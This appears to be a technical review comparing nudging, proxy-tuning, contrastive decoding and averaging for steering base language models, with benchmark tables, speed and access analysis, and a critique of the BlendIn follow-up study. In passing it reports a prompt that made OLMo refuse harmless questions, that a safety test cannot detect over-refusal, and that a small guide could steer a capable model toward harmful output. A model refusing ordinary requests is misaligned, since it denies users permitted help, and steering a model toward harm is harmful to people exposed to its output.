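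| Base model and test | Base, no examples | Base, developer's test | Nudged, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 10.0 | 56.8 | 46.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, GSM8K | 6.7 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MMLU | 17.7 | 75.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B, ARC-Challenge | 24.2 | 71.4 | 88.9 |

On GSM8K, nudging raised Gemma's score by 68 points, and a better prompt raised it by 67. For Llama 2, the prompt helped more than nudging did. The test conditions weren't the same, so small differences mean little, but most of the gain over the base model on these two tests seems to come from getting it to answer the question in a form that can be marked correct. In Fei's own tests, Gemma 2 27B scored 90.1% on ARC-Challenge without a guide when the prompt contained three examples of good answers, so the ARC-Challenge result may not be the exception it appears to be.

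Repairing the format is still useful to someone who has a base model and no aligned version, but it is not evidence that the guide improved the base model's arithmetic or knowledge.

### Nudging compared with examples in the prompt

The three examples come from Lin and colleagues, who designed a prompt that makes a base model behave like an assistant. The prompt contains general instructions followed by example answers about renewable energy, a detective's interrogation and a request for ways to torture a friend who stole money. The last answer points out the ethical problem and offers constructive advice. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every request.

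Fei and colleagues tested this prompt on the same base models that they nudged.

| Test | Llama 2 70B, examples | Llama 2 70B, nudged | Gemma 2 27B, examples | Gemma 2 27B, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.3 | 46.2 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| MMLU | 63.9 | 57.4 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.2 | 75.9 | 90.1 | 88.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 52.6 | 59.2 | 63.2 | 69.8 |
| Coin Flip | 9.2 | 57.4 | 9.2 | 42.7 |
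| Last Letter Concatenation | 8.7 | 38.7 | 62.0 | 86.0 |
| Average of all eleven tests | 46.6 | 57.9 | 59.8 | 70.3 |

The examples in the prompt worked better for general knowledge and science, while nudging worked much better for the symbolic puzzles. With OLMo, the difference in average scores was even larger, at 16.2 with the prompt and 40.8 with nudging, because the prompt led the model to treat harmless questions as unsafe and refuse them. OLMo scored zero on Coin Flip with the prompt.

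Lin's prompt was designed for conversation, and a prompt written for puzzles might have closed much of the gap. But developers would have to write a prompt for each kind of task and check that it suits each model. Nudging avoids that work because the guide responds to each request.

The two approaches did about equally well on open-ended requests. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. The prompt's average was slightly higher with Llama 2 (4.39 against 4.24) and Gemma 2 (4.45 against 4.41), and slightly lower with OLMo (3.25 against 3.28).

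### Guides from other families and of other sizes

An old guide can steer a new base model from another developer because the models exchange only text. Fei and colleagues tried this with Gemma 2 27B.

| Guide for Gemma 2 27B | GSM8K, guide alone | GSM8K, nudged | MMLU, guide alone | MMLU, nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, aligned | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
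| OLMo 7B, aligned | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |

With the Llama 2 guide, Gemma beat Llama 2 70B Chat, which scored 48.5 on GSM8K and 57.4 on MMLU. A developer could therefore get better results by moving an existing guide to a newer base model than by keeping the older aligned model. Much of that improvement comes from Gemma itself, which scored 74.0 on GSM8K without a guide in Google's test.

The choice of guide made little difference on MMLU but changed the GSM8K score by 31 points, even though all three guides were supposed to supply mainly style. A weak guide may introduce wrong steps or lead the base model into a poor way of solving the problem. Two successful guides from other families are too few to show that any pairing will work. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) later tested more pairs and found that some failed badly and that more intervention generally went with worse results.

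Fei and colleagues also varied the sizes of the base model and the guide separately, testing Gemma 2 models on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. A larger base model improved the results substantially, but a larger guide helped only slightly. They take this as further evidence that ability comes from pretraining and that tuning adds little.

Another possible explanation for the second result is that the guide writes so few of the tokens that its extra ability has little chance to affect the answer. On GSM8K, the nudged 27B model scored 74.6 and the directly tuned one 85.4. If a larger guide barely narrows that gap, much of it probably comes from positions where the base model was confident and the guide never acted.

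The threshold doesn't need precise adjustment. Fei and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 on the same three tests, and values between 0.2 and 0.5 worked well for all three model families. They recommend 0.3 or 0.4. In the main experiments, they used 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the others because those values gave the best results, so the scores may be slightly optimistic.

### Safety

The safety test uses 200 of the 1,000 requests in just-eval-instruct, a collection that Lin and colleagues assembled from existing datasets. These 200 are harmful requests or attempts to provoke unsafe answers, and the other 800 test helpfulness. GPT-4o rated each response in the safety test from 1 (promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions) to 5 (does not go along with the malicious intent at all).

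Fei and colleagues report that nudging made the base models much safer, with safety scores comparable to the aligned models'. For example, Gemma 2 27B alone answered the question about killing someone by recommending a gun, while the nudged model refused and suggested seeking professional help. This fits the earlier finding that changes in wording account for the whole safety gain in Llama 2. Refusals also depend heavily on the first few words, which the guide is likely to supply because base models tend to be unsure there.

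The test has several weaknesses:

- All 200 requests call for caution, so a model that refused everything could get a perfect score. The test can't detect over-refusal.
- An average rating can hide a small number of very dangerous answers.
- The thresholds were higher than in the main experiments for two of the three families (0.4 for Gemma 2 and 0.5 for OLMo), which gave the guide more control.
- All the requests were in English.

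It is also fairly easy to improve on a base model that has no safety instructions. In Lin's own experiments, with ChatGPT as the judge, three examples in the prompt raised the average safety rating of Llama 2 7B from 1.57 to 4.29, and eight raised it to 4.97. The aligned version scored 5.00.

Because of the confidence gate, the program never uses the guide if the base model is confident about how to continue a harmful answer. Fei and colleagues also warn that someone could steer a much more capable model with a small guide trained to produce harmful content.

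### Difficult instructions and newer models

Fei and colleagues describe one request, for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with Y, that nudging handled badly with all three model families. Without nudging, Llama 2 70B attempted this with "young, yummy, yogic, yodeling", though it soon began repeating itself. When nudged, it produced a polite introduction followed by "You are a helpful assistant", a line copied from the prompt. The guide's words had moved the base model away from a partly correct answer. OLMo 7B was unsure at every token, so its 1B guide wrote the entire response and also failed.

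The results for Llama 3 are more troubling, because they come from ordinary benchmarks. Here the 8B aligned model guided the 70B base model.

| Test | 70B base alone | 8B guide alone | 70B nudged | 70B aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 82.8 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 51.0 | 78.0 | 70.3 | 84.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| Date Understanding | 38.5 | 56.9 | 56.1 | 74.0 |
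| MMLU | 57.9 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 |

Nudging improved on the base model in all five tests, but it beat the guide only on MMLU, by just 1.3 points. In the other four, a developer would get better answers from the 8B guide alone, using much less compute.

Fei and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's post-training, which strengthened mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as style. On the MATH benchmark, the aligned 8B model scored 51.9 without examples, while the 70B base model scored 41.4 with them. The small model was therefore better at the task, and handing most of the writing back to the base model wasted that ability. Newer models also get extensive training in reasoning, so nudging would probably work on them more as it did on Llama 3 than as it did on Llama 2.

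Reinforcement learning still leaves most tokens unchanged, as Ouyang and colleagues also found. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning for mathematics. On competition problems, the predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions in one version and more than 83% in the other. The team then let the base model write solutions and replaced its token with one from the trained model wherever their predictions differed strongly. With the more heavily changed version, replacing 7.8% of the tokens raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8% to over 44%, about the same as the trained model's.

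Nudging would have trouble finding and supplying these few tokens. The researchers located the positions by running the trained 32B model, which nudging is meant to make unnecessary. In the more heavily changed version, some of the important changes were at positions where the base model had been confident, and a gate based on uncertainty would miss them. Most of the trained model's new first choices were already in the base model's top three, so Fei's definition would not have counted them as alignment-related. Supervised tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did.

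Uncertainty was a better signal in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which compared the base version of Qwen3-0.6B with the 8B reasoning model from the same family. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the notable disagreement between the two. These tokens came mainly near the start of a solution, often involved planning, and mostly fell where the base model was unsure. When the 8B model supplied the tokens where the two models strongly disagreed, the 0.6B base model did better than its own post-trained version.

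In that experiment, however, the guide was about 13 times the size of the model it steered. A small guide might act at the same points but fail to select the right plan.

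## The three methods side by side: one worked example, accuracy, speed and access

Contrastive decoding, proxy-tuning and nudging can each choose a different next token from the same scores. Suppose a model is about to start answering a request, and its vocabulary has only three tokens, "Answer", "Sure" and "The". The logits below are made up, and the probabilities are calculated from them.

| | "Answer" | "Sure" | "The" |
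|---|---|---|---|
| Large untuned model, logits | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Large untuned model, probabilities | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Small untuned model, logits | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Small untuned model, probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Small tuned model, logits | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Small tuned model, probabilities | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.07 |

With greedy decoding, the large model on its own outputs "Answer". The next table also includes plain averaging, which takes the mean of the probabilities from the large untuned model and the small tuned model.

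| Rule | "Answer" | "Sure" | "The" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding, score | −0.02 | −0.32 | +0.38 | "The" |
| Proxy-tuning, probability | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.13 | "Sure" |
| Averaging, probability | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | "Sure" |
| Nudging, threshold 0.4 | – | – | – | "Answer" |
| Nudging, threshold 0.5 | – | – | – | "Sure" |

Contrastive decoding does not use the tuned model. All three tokens pass its plausibility constraint, and it picks "The" because that is the only token to which the large model assigns a clearly higher probability than the small untuned model does. The later version of the rule also gives some weight to the large model's own scores. At $\beta = 0.5$ it scores the three tokens 2.1, 1.15 and 1.8, so it keeps "Answer". It would switch to "The" only if $\beta$ were above 1.25.

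Proxy-tuning takes the change that training made to the small model's scores (−1.2 for "Answer", +1.9 for "Sure" and −0.2 for "The") and adds it to the large model's scores, giving totals of 0.8, 3.1 and 1.3. About a quarter of this change would be enough to put "Sure" ahead.

Averaging also chooses "Sure", but for a different reason. It counts the small tuned model's full preference for a token, including any preference that existed before training. If the small untuned model had also given "Sure" a logit of 3.2, so that training had not changed that score, proxy-tuning would narrowly choose "The", while averaging would still choose "Sure".

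In nudging, the large model's top probability, here 0.49, determines which model writes the next token. If the threshold is 0.4, the large model continues, and if it is 0.5, the guide takes over and writes its own most probable token. The large model ranks "Sure" last, but this doesn't affect whether the guide takes over.

Nudging and proxy-tuning also differ when the large model is confident. If its logit for "Answer" were 3.5, the probability of "Answer" would be 0.81, and nudging would keep that token at either threshold. Proxy-tuning would still choose "Sure", with a probability of 0.62. It can therefore override a confident large model, whether that model is right or wrong.

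### Accuracy on the same questions

Fei and colleagues, who invented nudging, compared it with proxy-tuning and averaging on 200 questions from each of their eleven benchmarks. They used a smaller sample than in their main experiments because the other two methods took a lot of computation. The table gives average scores.

| Target and guide | Averaging | Proxy-tuning | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
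| Llama 2 70B, 7B guide | 48.0 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 2B guide | 65.9 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| OLMo 7B, 1B guide | 36.9 | 36.3 | 42.0 |

Nudging scored highest with all three model families, by about 5 to 10 points. These gaps are too large to be sampling noise, which should be only a point or two when averaged over so many questions. Proxy-tuning did no better than averaging with OLMo and clearly worse with Gemma 2, although it needs an extra model.

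The Gemma 2 results show how much one test can affect the average.

| Gemma 2 27B, 2B guide | Averaging | Proxy-tuning | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.0 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| MultiArith | 97.2 | 97.2 | 92.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.0 | 75.0 | 70.5 |
| MMLU | 59.5 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| StrategyQA | 65.5 | 51.0 | 64.5 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 49.3 | 25.3 | 86.0 |
| Average without Last Letter Concatenation | 67.5 | 64.8 | 69.4 |

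Proxy-tuning scored slightly higher than nudging in arithmetic, but a difference of 2 or 3 points on 200 questions means little. Most of nudging's lead over averaging comes from one test, joining the last letters of names. Its lead over proxy-tuning depends less on any single test, and is still about 4 to 5 points in each model family without the test where nudging gained most.

Fei and colleagues tested a restricted form of proxy-tuning. The original method uses the scores of the whole vocabulary, but they called the models through an API that returned each model's 100 most likely tokens, and considered only tokens on all three lists. This version cannot promote a token that is missing from either untuned model's list, as the original can. The marker that ends an answer may be such a token, since base models often continue generating text after answering. The restriction could also help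 by excluding absurd tokens.

Some evidence suggests that the restriction did little harm with Llama 2. With the same three models, the restricted version scored 42.5 on GSM8K, and Liu and colleagues' full version scored 32.0. Fei's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and Liu's did not, which probably explains much of the difference. No similar comparison is available for Gemma 2, where proxy-tuning did worst relative to the other methods.

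Nudging had other advantages. Fei and colleagues chose its threshold for the best results, and their program included rules to stop repetition and end the answer. They describe no such help for the two baselines. The comparison is good evidence that nudging can compete with proxy-tuning on short questions, but showing that nudging is more accurate would take a test with full scores and equal tuning.

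### An independent test on invented software packages

Language models that write code sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes to decoding reduce the problem. It compares contrastive decoding with nudging but does not include proxy-tuning.

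They asked eight instruction-tuned models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters for suitable packages, with 1,000 requests for each of four programming languages. The percentages below are the share of recommended packages that did not exist, averaged from their results for each model and language.

| | All eight models | Two DeepSeek models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.7 | 30.9 | 29.3 |
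| Greedy decoding | 25.6 | 37.3 | 21.7 |
| Contrastive decoding | 29.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 |
| Nudging | 26.5 | 54.9 | 17.1 |

On average, contrastive decoding was no better than ordinary sampling, and nudging was slightly worse than greedy decoding, which needs no second model. But nudging had by far the highest rate of the four methods for the two DeepSeek models and the lowest for the six models from other developers.

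A model can also get a low rate by recommending fewer packages. For Python, the nudged models named 17,628 packages in total, compared with 47,796 under greedy decoding. Djire and colleagues therefore measured whether the packages were relevant to the task, and greedy decoding did best on every version of this measure. When they asked for complete programs, 29% of the Rust programs from one nudged DeepSeek model contained syntax errors.

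This test is only partly relevant to nudging as Fei and colleagues designed it, because the targets could already follow instructions and the guide was the largest model in the target's family instead of a small one. The test also used one fixed setting per method for every model. Searching the package registry and adding the results to the prompt cut the average to 18.1%, lower than with any of the decoding methods. This is unsurprising, because choosing between tokens does not tell a model which packages exist.

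### How many times each model has to run

The compute needed for steering depends mainly on the number of forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the network, and a model normally needs one for every token it writes. The table shows the number of passes for a 100-token answer, assuming that nudging hands over to the guide model ten times and keeps one of its tokens each time.

| Method | Passes by the large model | Passes by small models |
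|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 100 | 0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 100 |
| Averaging | 100 | 100 |
| Proxy-tuning | 100 | 200 |
| Nudging | 100 | up to 160 |

Nudging saves no large-model passes here, because the program has to run the large model at every position to measure its confidence, even where the guide then supplies the token. Most of the guide's passes come from its 16-token lookahead at each hand-over. Without the lookahead, the guide would need only about ten passes, because it can read the tokens the large model has written since the last hand-over in a single pass.

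Proxy-tuning needs the most passes, and most of them don't change the output. Liu and colleagues found that it changed the large model's top choice at 13.5% of positions on GSM8K, 17.3% on open-ended instructions and 24.6% on the toxicity test. The changes were most common at the start of an answer, but steering only the first few tokens had limited success because the untuned model tended to fall back into repeating itself endlessly.

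### Measured speed

Fei and colleagues timed the three methods on 100 GSM8K problems with Gemma 2 models. Nudging took 286 seconds, while averaging took 3,026 and proxy-tuning took 5,330, so nudging was 18.6 times as fast as proxy-tuning. This ratio is a poor guide to the speeds of a well-built system, because the test used separate API calls without prefix caching.

With prefix caching, a model stores its intermediate results for the text so far and processes only the new tokens. Without it, every call processes the whole text again. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 200, each model processes about 300 tokens in all with caching. If a program makes a new call for every token and nothing is cached, each model processes 39,900.

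Averaging and proxy-tuning call every model for every token, since the program must combine the scores before any model can continue. Nudging lets a model write several tokens per call, so it calls each of its two models only about once for every ten tokens. Based on the number of calls alone, nudging should be about 10 times as fast as averaging and 15 times as fast as proxy-tuning. In measurements it was 10.6 and 18.6 times as fast, so most of the speedup comes from making fewer calls.

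The same version of nudging also wastes much of the large model's output, because it requests 16 tokens at a time and discards everything from the first uncertain token onward. On open-ended requests, it discarded 47.5% of Gemma 2's tokens, 73.3% of Llama 2's and 76.0% of OLMo's. A customer who pays for each generated token would also pay for the discarded ones.

With caching, Llama 2 70B nudged by the 7B chat model ran at 0.87 times the speed of the 70B model alone, so each answer took about 15% longer. Liu and colleagues timed proxy-tuning with its three models running one after another, and compared it with the directly tuned model. These are their results for a 512-token answer.

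| Target | Directly tuned | Proxy-tuned | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 16.4 s | 41.6 s | 2.5 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.7 s | 88.2 s | 1.6 times |

The comparison is rough because the two groups used different hardware and software, but it suggests that proxy-tuning takes perhaps 1.4 times as long as nudging for a 70B target, far less than 18.6 times. The slowdown is worse for the 13B target because the two added 7B models are large relative to it. In a pilot test, Liu and colleagues roughly matched the tuned model's speed by running the three models in parallel, but this took three GPUs instead of one.

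Letting one model draft tokens for the others to check, which speeds up contrastive decoding and proxy-tuning, also works for averaging. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Ensemble*, give a general rule, under which the program accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{r(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the proposing model's distribution and $r$ is the combined distribution. If the program rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under $r$ than under $q$, in proportion to the difference.

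In the worked example with averaging, the small tuned model proposes "Sure" with probability 0.86, but the average gives it only 0.54. The program therefore accepts "Sure" about 63% of the time, which brings the word's overall probability down to exactly 0.54. It always accepts "Answer" and "The", and when it rejects "Sure" it picks one of these two instead, which raises their probabilities to the averaged values.

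This made averaging two models 1.34 to 1.62 times as fast as running both at every token, and contrastive decoding 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast. The gains were largest for code, where the models' predictions are most alike. For contrastive decoding, Fu and colleagues used a weak subtraction strength of 0.1, and the speedup shrank as they increased it to 0.5.

### What each method needs from the target

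| Method | What the target must reveal | Shared tokeniser | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding | Scores of all plausible tokens | Yes | One, untuned |
| Proxy-tuning | Scores of the whole vocabulary | Yes | Two, before and after tuning |
| Averaging | Probabilities of at least the top few tokens | Yes | One, aligned |
| Nudging | Probability of the top token | No | One, aligned |

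Converting the predictions to bytes removes the need for a shared tokeniser but slows generation. Nudging needs the least access to the model. With greedy decoding, the model outputs its most probable token, so the program only needs the probability of each output token.

Anyone running an open-weight model can read every score, so these requirements rule out few targets except those with a different tokeniser. But they can also train the target with modest resources. Liu and colleagues compared proxy-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

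| Test and target | Proxy-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 13B | 55.9 | 66.0 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 2 70B | 62.7 | 75.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 13B | 43.9 | 32.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 70B | 53.9 | 63.0 |

LoRA was more accurate in three of the four comparisons, including both with the 70B model, and it leaves only one model to run after training. But on the same four GPUs, training the 70B model with LoRA on TriviaQA took 459 hours, while fully training the 7B guide took 30 hours. Proxy-tuning is therefore easier to justify for quick experiments than for a system that will answer millions of requests.

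### Access to closed models

The provider of a closed model decides what a steering program can access. The rules for OpenAI's interface, for example, have changed several times and differ between models. When Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3.5, they could see five log-probabilities per token. OpenAI has since published sample code that requests the most likely tokens from GPT-4o, and a developer in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano.

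Access to log-probabilities is less reliable with newer models. A post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that OpenAI's reasoning models have not provided them since o1-preview. According to a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, GPT-5.4 returned 20 log-probabilities, but GPT-5.4 mini did not, even with reasoning switched off. These are reports from individual users, but they fit OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, which warns that parameter support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

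OpenAI lets developers switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Earlier models provided log-probabilities only with reasoning switched off. If the same restriction still applies, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot provide them.

Twenty log-probabilities are more than enough for nudging's confidence gate. Proxy-tuning could work with them in a limited form, by running the small models locally and adjusting only the 20 tokens on the target's list, but the offset could then never promote a token from outside that list. The small models would also need the target's vocabulary, which is possible in principle because, as Liu and colleagues point out, OpenAI has published GPT-4's tokeniser.

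To steer a whole response, the program needs not only log-probabilities but also a way to give the target model a partly written answer and have it continue from exactly that point. The GPT-3.5 interface did not allow this, and the same restriction would stop nudging after its first hand-over.

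## When a guide makes things worse: nudging tested across model pairs

Nudging lets a developer pair almost any small aligned model with almost any target, but its inventors tried only a few pairs from different families. Gan, Li and Luo tested more of these pairs in *To Intervene or Not* (July 2026) and found that guides differed greatly in how much they helped, and that some made the target perform worse than it did alone.

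The nine models come from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Three small aligned models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B) each guided three larger untuned ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B), giving nine pairs. The six benchmarks were GSM8K, MMLU, ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and two safety tests. One of these, XSTest, mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The guide took over whenever the larger model's top token had a probability below 0.4.

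### Six pairs compared

The table shows accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions, so one point is one question.

| Guide | Target | Target alone | Nudged | Target's aligned version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Llama | 11 | 27 | 87 | 21% |
| Qwen | Gemma | 32 | 54 | 86 | 41% |
| Gemma | Llama | 11 | 59 | 87 | 63% |
| Llama | Gemma | 32 | 67 | 86 | 65% |
| Llama | Llama | 11 | 58 | 87 | 62% |
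| Gemma | Gemma | 32 | 66 | 86 | 63% |

Nudging helped in all six pairs, but the Qwen guide helped much less than the other two. Pairing models from the same family made no visible difference.

As in earlier tests, the untuned Llama's 11% probably has more to do with format than with arithmetic, since Hayase and colleagues got 55.3% from the same model with worked examples in the prompt. The best guide therefore did only slightly better than a good prompt, and the Qwen guide did about half as well.

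Nudging clearly did harm on TruthfulQA. One of the two untuned targets scored 58% alone and at least 7 points lower with every guide. The six nudged pairs scored between 40% and 51%. The three guides scored between 46% and 50% on their own, which is too narrow a range to explain which pairs did badly.

### A high intervention rate as a warning sign

Across the pairs, the more tokens the guide supplied, the worse the combined system tended to do. This correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, but not on the other three benchmarks. The researchers call it the "intervention paradox", and they advise developers to adjust the settings if results are poor and the intervention rate is above 20%.

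That figure is only a rough threshold. On GSM8K, the Qwen guide supplied 23% of the tokens for Gemma, and accuracy still rose by 22 points. The guide's share of tokens also depends on the test. With Llama guiding Gemma, it was 10.0% on GSM8K, 16.6% on TruthfulQA and 22.9% on XSTest, so the same pair can be below the threshold on one test and above it on another.

Nine pairs are also a small sample, so a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to reach significance. The relationship on those three benchmarks must therefore have looked strong. But the pairs aren't independent, because each guide and each target appears in three of them. A single guide with high rates and low scores with every target could produce most of the correlation.

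The small sample matters even more for a negative result in the same study. The researchers suspected that guidance might fail when the two models assign high probability to different words, so they measured how far the models' 50 most likely tokens overlapped. The overlap did not correlate significantly with performance on any benchmark (coefficients were between −0.25 and 0.05). A second measure, based on the tokens that make up 90% of the probability, gave the same result.

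They argue that 50 tokens is a generous cutoff, which makes a real relationship easier to detect. But the power of the test depends mainly on the number of pairs. With nine pairs, the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about a quarter of the time, so vocabulary overlap may still matter.

### From one bad word to more hand-overs

The researchers attribute the correlation to a feedback loop in which an unsuitable word from the guide leaves the target with low confidence in the next token too, so the program uses the guide again.

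A correlation across pairs can't show that the guide's words affect the target's confidence. A guide that supplies bad words would lower the scores even without such an effect, and a target may be unsure simply because the questions are hard. But hard questions can't be the whole explanation, because the guide's share of the tokens changes when only the guide changes. On the full GSM8K test, Llama supplied 10.0% of the tokens when guiding Gemma, and Qwen supplied 23.5%. The target, the questions and the threshold were the same, so the guide's words must have affected how sure Gemma was later in the answer.

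Experiments outside nudging support parts of the explanation. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures uncertainty by the branching factor, roughly the number of next tokens a model is effectively choosing between. Replacing the beginning of a model's text with random tokens made the branching factor jump, which is causal evidence that unexpected text increases a model's uncertainty.

The branching factor then fell again as the model continued writing, so a single bad word need not start a lasting spiral; the guide would have to keep supplying bad words. Random tokens are also much more disruptive than a badly chosen word. In the same study, a Llama 3 8B guide nudged the untuned 70B model mostly near the start of its answers, and the larger model then became more certain. A suitable guide can therefore reduce the need for further hand-overs.

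Errors in earlier text can also cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for a running total. They edited the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, including the larger models. Models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected.

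*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect on eight reasoning tasks. When the text contained failed attempts, performance fell by 10 to 20% across 11 models, and new attempts repeated the structure of the old mistakes. These two studies measured accuracy rather than confidence, so they support the idea that bad guidance spreads, but not that it triggers more hand-overs.

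Rejecting all further guidance once the intervention rate passed 15% lowered GSM8K accuracy in all four pairs tested, which suggests that the problem was not too many hand-overs.

| Guide and target | Nudging | Nudging with a 15% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen and Gemma | 54 | 46 |
| Gemma and Llama | 59 | 55 |
| Llama and Gemma | 67 | 58 |

The largest drop came in the pair whose hand-over rate averages only about 10%. This may be because hand-overs cluster at the start of an answer. If the program calculates the rate as it writes, an answer that opens with a word from the guide starts at 100%, and the cap cuts off the guide immediately.

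The cap failed, which shows that reducing hand-overs isn't enough to improve results. This doesn't rule out the vicious circle, because the bad words may already be in the text when the cap takes effect. A more direct test would insert one word from either a good or a bad guide into the same text, then measure the target's confidence over the next tokens without further guidance.

### How BlendIn mixes the two models

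The researchers' remedy, called BlendIn, keeps nudging's confidence gate, but when the gate opens, the program mixes the two models' predictions instead of taking the guide's word:

$$P(w) = \alpha\,P_{\text{guide}}(w) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{target}}(w)$$

It then picks the token $w$ with the highest combined probability. The weight $\alpha$ depends on how confident each model is and how much they agree, so an unreliable guide should have less influence. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula is a plain average, and at $\alpha = 1$, the guide alone chooses the token.

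In the earlier three-token example, the target gave "Answer" a probability of 0.49 and "Sure" 0.22, while the guide gave them 0.06 and 0.86. If the threshold is raised to 0.5, the gate opens, and "Sure" is chosen when $\alpha$ is above about 0.25. Below that, "Answer" is still chosen, whereas nudging would have replaced it with "Sure".

Reducing the guide's weight when the two models disagree, as this design does, can weaken good guidance as well as bad, because a guide is most useful when it supplies a word that the target would not have chosen. The researchers also tested a stricter rule, which accepted the guide's token only if the target also ranked it highly and the guide was the more confident of the two. Under this rule, GSM8K accuracy fell from 66% to 41% for the pair of Gemma models and from 58% to 45% for the pair of Llama models. BlendIn avoided these losses and matched nudging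 on both pairs.

Mixing probabilities also brings back the problem of different vocabularies. For models from different families, BlendIn takes the 100 most likely tokens from each model and combines only those that both models have. The researchers report that at least about half of the 100 tokens overlap on average. This doesn't solve the problem for words that the two models split into tokens differently.

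### Gains that disappear on the full tests

*To Intervene or Not* reports improvements of up to 50% on "challenging model pairs". The 50% comes from Llama guiding Gemma on 100 XSTest prompts, where the score rose from 10% to 15%, a difference of five responses. Even if BlendIn corrected five responses and spoiled none, the result would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. Elsewhere, the paper cites this pair as an example of one that already worked well with nudging.

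They also ran three pairs on full test sets. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Guide and target | Nudging | BlendIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen and Llama | 29 ± 2.4 | 29 ± 2.4 |
| GSM8K | Llama and Gemma | 59 ± 2.7 | 59 ± 2.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen and Gemma | 50 ± 2.7 | 50 ± 2.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen and Llama | 46 ± 3.4 | 47 ± 3.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama and Gemma | 48 ± 3.4 | 48 ± 3.4 |
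| TruthfulQA | Qwen and Gemma | 44 ± 3.4 | 44 ± 3.4 |
| XSTest | Qwen and Llama | 52 ± 6.2 | 54 ± 6.2 |
| XSTest | Llama and Gemma | 90 ± 3.7 | 90 ± 3.7 |
| XSTest | Qwen and Gemma | 47 ± 6.2 | 48 ± 6.2 |

The intervals overlap in every row. Six of the nine results are identical after rounding, and the largest gain is 2 points. Both methods used the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could detect smaller differences than these intervals can, but gains this small would have little practical value.

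Some of the study's figures are also inconsistent. With Llama guiding Gemma, nudging scored 67% on 100 GSM8K questions and 59% on the full test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the same pair's XSTest scores were 10% and 90%, which are too far apart for chance to explain.

Even the scores on the 100 XSTest prompts don't look comparable with one another. The aligned versions of the two targets scored about 15%, while two of the 1B guides scored 94% and 96%. The confidence intervals on the full test suggest a sample of about 250 prompts. XSTest has 450, of which 250 are harmless, so the full-test scores may measure willingness to answer harmless requests instead of safety. Either way, these figures are not good evidence that BlendIn makes a model safer.

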